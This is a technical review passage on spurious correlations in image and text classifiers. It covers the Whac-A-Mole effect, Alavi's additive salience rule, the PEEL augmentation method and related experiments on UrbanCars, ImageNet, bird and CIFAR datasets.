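Augmentation usually randomises only some of the spurious features in a photograph, because an engineer can randomise only those that somebody has identified. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that making a network rely less on one spurious feature often made it rely more on another.

### City cars, country cars and cartons

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and placing another object beside each car. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the object may be a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each of these spurious features matches the car in 95% of images, independently of the other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25% of images.

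The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost on images with wrong features, compared with its accuracy on the training distribution.

| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F, which alters spurious features | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
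| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix tripled the loss from a wrong background and more than halved the loss from a wrong object. We would expect this from Oh and Yun's analysis, since the background fills most of the image and the object is small. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also tested four methods that use labels for the spurious features. One of them, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. With labels for the background only, it reduced the drop in accuracy from a wrong background from 14.6 to 4.2 points but increased the drop from a wrong object from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object only, the drop from a wrong background rose from 15.4 to 31.4. The other three methods showed the same pattern. But in all eight runs, the networks did better than standard training on images with both features wrong.

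The network also learned the two features at different times. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. This difference in timing is a problem for Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to images that an early network misclassifies. When JTT used the mistakes from the first epoch, the loss from a wrong background fell to 8.1 points and the loss from a wrong object rose to 13.3. When it used the mistakes from the second epoch, the losses were 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. TADA also selects its images at a single point early in training, so it might have the same problem.

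Li and colleagues found a spurious feature in ImageNet that affects nearly every vision model they tested. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, but no test photographs of cartons do. When they put a similar watermark on every test photograph, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

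They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at the watermark, texture or background. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost when each feature changed in the test images.

| Augmentation | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Restyled images | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
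| New backgrounds | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 6.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each augmentation. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image contains and weights the layers accordingly. A single last layer trained with all three augmentations also removed most of the reliance on the watermark, so much of the ensemble's improvement there came from the combined augmentations rather than the separate layers.

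The increases in this table are too small to be good evidence of the Whac-a-Mole effect. Restyling also raised the accuracy gained on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but this 6-point difference is only three images, because the class has 50 test images. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

### An additive rule

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains these results with a linear model. Each input has one good feature and several spurious ones, and each feature indicates either the correct label or the opposite one. Given the label, the features are independent. If a feature is right with probability p in training, its salience is

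s = log(p/(1 − p)).

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of 0. One that is right 73% of the time has a salience of 1, and one that is right 88% of the time has a salience of 2.

With unlimited data, logistic regression adds a feature's salience to the score of the class it indicates. Randomising a spurious feature makes it right half of the time, so its weight becomes zero. If the good feature is right, the model therefore classifies an image correctly exactly when this margin is positive:

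salience of the good feature + saliences of the remaining spurious features that are right − saliences of those that are wrong.

Suppose the salience is 1 for the cow, 2 for the background and 1.5 for a watermark. The table gives the margin for each group of images.

| Randomised | Neither wrong | Background wrong | Watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
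| Background | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Watermark | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without augmentation, the model correctly classifies a cow on grass with the wrong watermark, because the cow and the grass together outweigh the watermark. Randomising the background removes the grass's contribution, so the margin falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The weight on the watermark has not changed, and the model does worse on these images only because the grass no longer offsets it.

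The worst group is the one where every remaining spurious feature points to the wrong label. Randomising another feature removes a negative term from this group's margin, which here rises from −2.5 to −0.5 and then to 1. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as augmentation covers more features, although it can stay at zero until nearly all of them are covered. Another group can get worse if the newly randomised feature pointed to its correct label. The model starts to misclassify that group if its margin was positive but no larger than the feature's salience.

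Randomising only some of the spurious features can be enough. If the watermark had a salience of 0.8, for example, randomising the background alone would work, because the cow would outweigh the watermark. The most efficient approach is to randomise the most salient spurious features first and stop when the good feature outweighs those that remain.

Randomising spurious features also lowers accuracy on the training distribution. In the example, accuracy falls from 91% to 82% when the model can no longer use the background, and to 73% when it can use only the cow.

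Alavi proves the same rule for training data in which the good feature and the remaining spurious features always predict the label correctly. Gradient descent then converges to the classifier with the widest margin, and a feature's salience is the square of its magnitude. Salience therefore measures strength in this case and reliability in the earlier one. Hermann and colleagues varied these two properties separately. Neither definition of salience covers features that are rare or complex.

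### Four spurious features on cats and dogs

Alavi tested the rule on a deep network by adding four spurious features to the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of training images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch was 99.2% accurate on the training distribution but 0.0% on the worst group.

| Features randomised | Average worst-group accuracy |
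|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

The animal was less salient than any of the four features, so under the rule only complete coverage should work. Accuracy on the training distribution fell to 73.0%, about what the network could achieve from the animals alone.

For these networks, the main part of the loss was computed only on altered images. When the augmentation altered half the images, worst-group accuracy with complete coverage was only 40.3%, because the spurious features still predicted the label in the other half.

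The rule also correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly randomised feature had pointed to the correct label and another spurious feature still pointed to a wrong one.

Randomising another feature lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average in groups whose wrong features were all randomised already, although the prediction was that it would have no effect there. Most of the loss came when the last feature was randomised, because until then the network had used a spurious feature to help it classify some hard-to-recognise animals correctly. Worst-group accuracy also fell significantly in 2 of the 32 possible steps from one set of randomised features to a larger one, though by less than a point and when it was already near zero.

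In a further experiment, Alavi added four more spurious features and randomised only the original four. On images where only the new features were wrong, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Training the network to ignore some spurious features, such as a patch and a tint, did not make it ignore others, such as a dot or a stripe.

### Birds with watermarks

Alavi repeated the test with photographs of land and water birds. The background matched the bird type in 95% of training images, and a watermark matched the bird type in 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

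Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. The directions of these changes match the linear rule, but the harm to individual groups was much milder than in the cow example.

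In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, using images with backgrounds, watermarks or both. Networks trained with both features generally scored between those trained with only one, which the additive rule does not predict. Under that rule, a network that also learns the watermark should do better on images with the wrong background only if their watermark is right. The test images had random backgrounds, watermarks from the wrong class, or both, so learning the watermark should not have helped. Real networks may divide their reliance among the available features in a way the linear model does not capture.

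Zhao and colleagues' own method randomly masks part of a transformer's attention (the weights that determine how much each patch or word contributes), so that the network cannot always concentrate on the same region. They report better OOD accuracy on images and text. The method does not require anyone to name the spurious features, but like Cutout, it can hide a good feature as easily as a spurious one.

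### Edits that change the animal

An automatic editor may turn the cow into a horse while replacing the background and still keep the label "cow". Suppose this happens in a share δ of the edited images. The good feature's reliability in training then falls from p to p − δ(2p − 1). If the remaining spurious features have a total salience of R, the model classifies every group correctly only if

δ < (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1),

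where σ is the logistic function. For a good feature that is right 95% of the time and spurious features that are each right 80% of the time, the tolerance is 50% if the augmentation randomises every spurious feature, 17% if it misses one and 1% if it misses two.

If the remaining spurious features always match the label in training, a single bad edit can ruin the model. When an edit produces a horse labelled "cow", the widest-margin classifier fits both that example and the real cows by ignoring the animal and using only the spurious features. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. Penalising large weights prevented this. A genuine training example in which a remaining spurious feature doesn't match the label also pushes the classifier towards using the animal.

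On the bird photographs, randomising only the background again left the network sensitive to bad edits. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped the bird for one of the other type. Randomising both features made the network more tolerant, but the predicted limits of 10% and 50% were too high. Alavi had assumed classes of equal size, whereas only 21% of the birds were water birds. A corrected formula gives limits of 3% and 21%, which match the results better, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. On the cat and dog images there was no sharp limit. With complete coverage, worst-group accuracy declined gradually from 73.3% without bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of the edits were bad.

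Adding a loss term that trains the network to give the same prediction for an image and its edited copy made bad edits more harmful. With both features randomised and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 85.9% with this term and 96.9% without it. The term is useful when an edit changes only the background, but with a bad edit it trains the network to treat two different birds alike.

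Automatic checks can miss edits that alter the object itself. Alavi trained a second network to find edits that change the classifier's predictions, and used CLIP to reject those that altered the animal. The network learned to paint over the animals, and CLIP accepted 79% of the damaging edits to cats and dogs and 92% of those to birds. Repainting only the area outside the object's outline works better. This almost never altered the object, whereas InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows text instructions, redrew it in at least 75% of its edits.

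### Finding the features

No method can tell good features from spurious ones using only the original training data. Suppose the animal and the background in an image usually indicate the same label. An engineer might want the label to follow either one, and no one can tell which from the training data alone. On images where they disagree, a classifier that is right 90% of the time when the label follows the animal would be right only 10% of the time if the label followed the background.

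*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Water birds live near water, so an engineer could anticipate that feature. Li and colleagues suspect that the watermark on cartons also reflects a real correlation, among photographs on the web, and they also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a much larger collection of web images. But the watermark is harder to anticipate, so someone has to inspect the images or the network to notice it.

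Alavi's method, PEEL, measures how much each edit in a list changes the classifier's score. It keeps the edits that affect the score more than harmless changes do, checks a sample of them for damage, retrains the network and repeats. In the linear model, the change in the score is proportional to a feature's salience, so PEEL can find the most salient features first.

Counting how often an edit changes the predicted class works less well than measuring the change in scores. With eight spurious features, changing one rarely alters the prediction because the other seven still indicate the same class. The counting test found none of the features in three of five runs. The score-based test found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy reached 71.2%.

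A version called MD-PEEL also proposes the edits. It uses a vision-language model to describe images that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, compares them with images classified with high confidence, and turns the differences into hypotheses. On UrbanCars it identified both the background and the object. Alavi had specified in advance a strict keyword test of whether MD-PEEL found the right features, and it passed on only two of five datasets, or four if plural forms counted.

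### Exact edits and generated ones

In some datasets, the images are made of separate layers, so a program can replace the background or watermark without changing the object. For others, an image generator has to make the edits. The table compares worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In Spawrious, it predicts a dog's breed, and the spurious feature is the location.

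| Dataset | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, easier split | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, harder split | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

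For the exact edits, MD-PEEL had access to the operations that each dataset's creators used, such as swapping the background. It only had to choose the right ones, so these results do not show that it can invent suitable edits.

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but they often failed to change the spurious feature. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background type, and none of the three editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. The network therefore effectively trained on a mixture of edited and unedited images, which had also worked poorly on the cats and dogs.

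In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) make more use of each generated image. They cut out the bird, generate four new backgrounds for it and first train the network to give similar outputs for the same bird on different backgrounds. These copies share only the bird, whereas two crops of one photograph usually share some background as well.

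The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, or 89.6% without the matching step. It also uses GroupDRO with group labels, and Yadav and colleagues report 91.6% for GroupDRO alone, so the generated images helped only when combined with matching. They randomise only the background, so their results do not show whether the network's reliance on other spurious features changes.

Coverage was also a problem with text. Alavi trained BERT on natural language inference and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap. A language model rewrote the training pairs in 12 ways that should preserve the answer, such as adding a distracting phrase or changing the style. Accuracy on HANS rose from 59.0% to 64.7% with all 12 kinds of rewrite. It reached 62.4% with the kinds PEEL selected and 62.8% with MD-PEEL's own rewrites. A method designed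 to counter the known reliance on word overlap reached 69.8%.

The rewrites barely covered word overlap, the feature that HANS tests. In at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites, the second sentence used only words from the first but wasn't implied by it, and MD-PEEL never proposed overlap as a cause of the mistakes. Adding one kind of rewrite at a time also produced a Whac-a-Mole step. Adding only the rewrites with longer second sentences lowered accuracy on HANS to 56.6%, and accuracy recovered to 62.3% only after other kinds were added.

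### Features not learned and features not used

A network may fail on a cow in the desert because it never learned to detect cows, or because it can detect them but gives more weight to the sand. Retraining only the last layer helps distinguish these causes, because it can reweight the network's features but not create new ones.

With the cats and dogs, Alavi froze the earlier layers of the standard network and retrained its last layer with all four spurious features randomised. Worst-group accuracy reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when all the layers could change. The 19.0% varied widely between runs, but another method, which retrained the last layer on validation images with random spurious features, reached only 43.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The earlier layers had apparently learned little that a last layer could use to tell cats from dogs.

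With the bird photographs, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. ImageNet contains many bird species, so the pretrained network could probably already recognise much of what distinguishes the two types.

The two experiments differ in more than pretraining, since the bird photographs were also larger and had fewer spurious features. Training the bird network from scratch would be a better test of whether pretraining explains the different results.

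Alavi's logistic model describes only the failure to use a feature. Its weight on the good feature is the same whichever spurious features the augmentation randomises, so randomising more of them helps only by removing weights that oppose the good feature. The cat and dog network behaved more like the networks in the theory of gradient starvation. Four easy features were enough to classify almost every image, and once the network had learned to use them, the images had little further effect on training. Randomising all four made the network learn the animals.

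The ImageNet results also suggest that augmentation can change the features themselves. For a ResNet-50 trained entirely with CutMix, adding the watermark to the test images reduced accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 26.7 for standard training. When Li and colleagues used CutMix only to retrain the last layer, accuracy fell by 25.8 points, about the same as the 25.4 without CutMix. The fully trained networks may also have differed in other training settings.

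### More than one good feature

Alavi's model has a single good feature, which is present in every image, so it doesn't show whether a network learns several good features when some are rare. Suppose an augmentation randomises every background and watermark, but only 10 of 1,000 photographs show left-facing cows. The additive rule predicts success in every group, but the network could still memorise those 10 photographs from random details of the animals. Randomising the backgrounds would slow memorisation by replacing some of the noise, but unlike flipping the images, it would not make left-facing cows more common.

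This failure might barely lower worst-group accuracy. The groups depend only on which spurious features are wrong, so each group contains both left- and right-facing cows. If 1% of the cows in every group face left and the network guesses on them, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The theorem by Shen and colleagues covers the opposite case, in which the data contains no spurious features and flips let the network learn all K good ones.

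Having several good features also creates a risk that the augmentation will randomise one of them. Suppose the animal has a salience of 1, its habitat 0.8 and a watermark 1.5. Together, the animal and habitat outweigh a wrong watermark by 0.3. If an engineer treats the habitat as spurious and randomises it, the margin falls to −0.5, and the model misclassifies every image with the wrong watermark. Joshi and He found that when edits change the label, a model can similarly ignore good features that the edits left unchanged. Alavi's guarantee that worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage increases applies only when every randomised feature is spurious.
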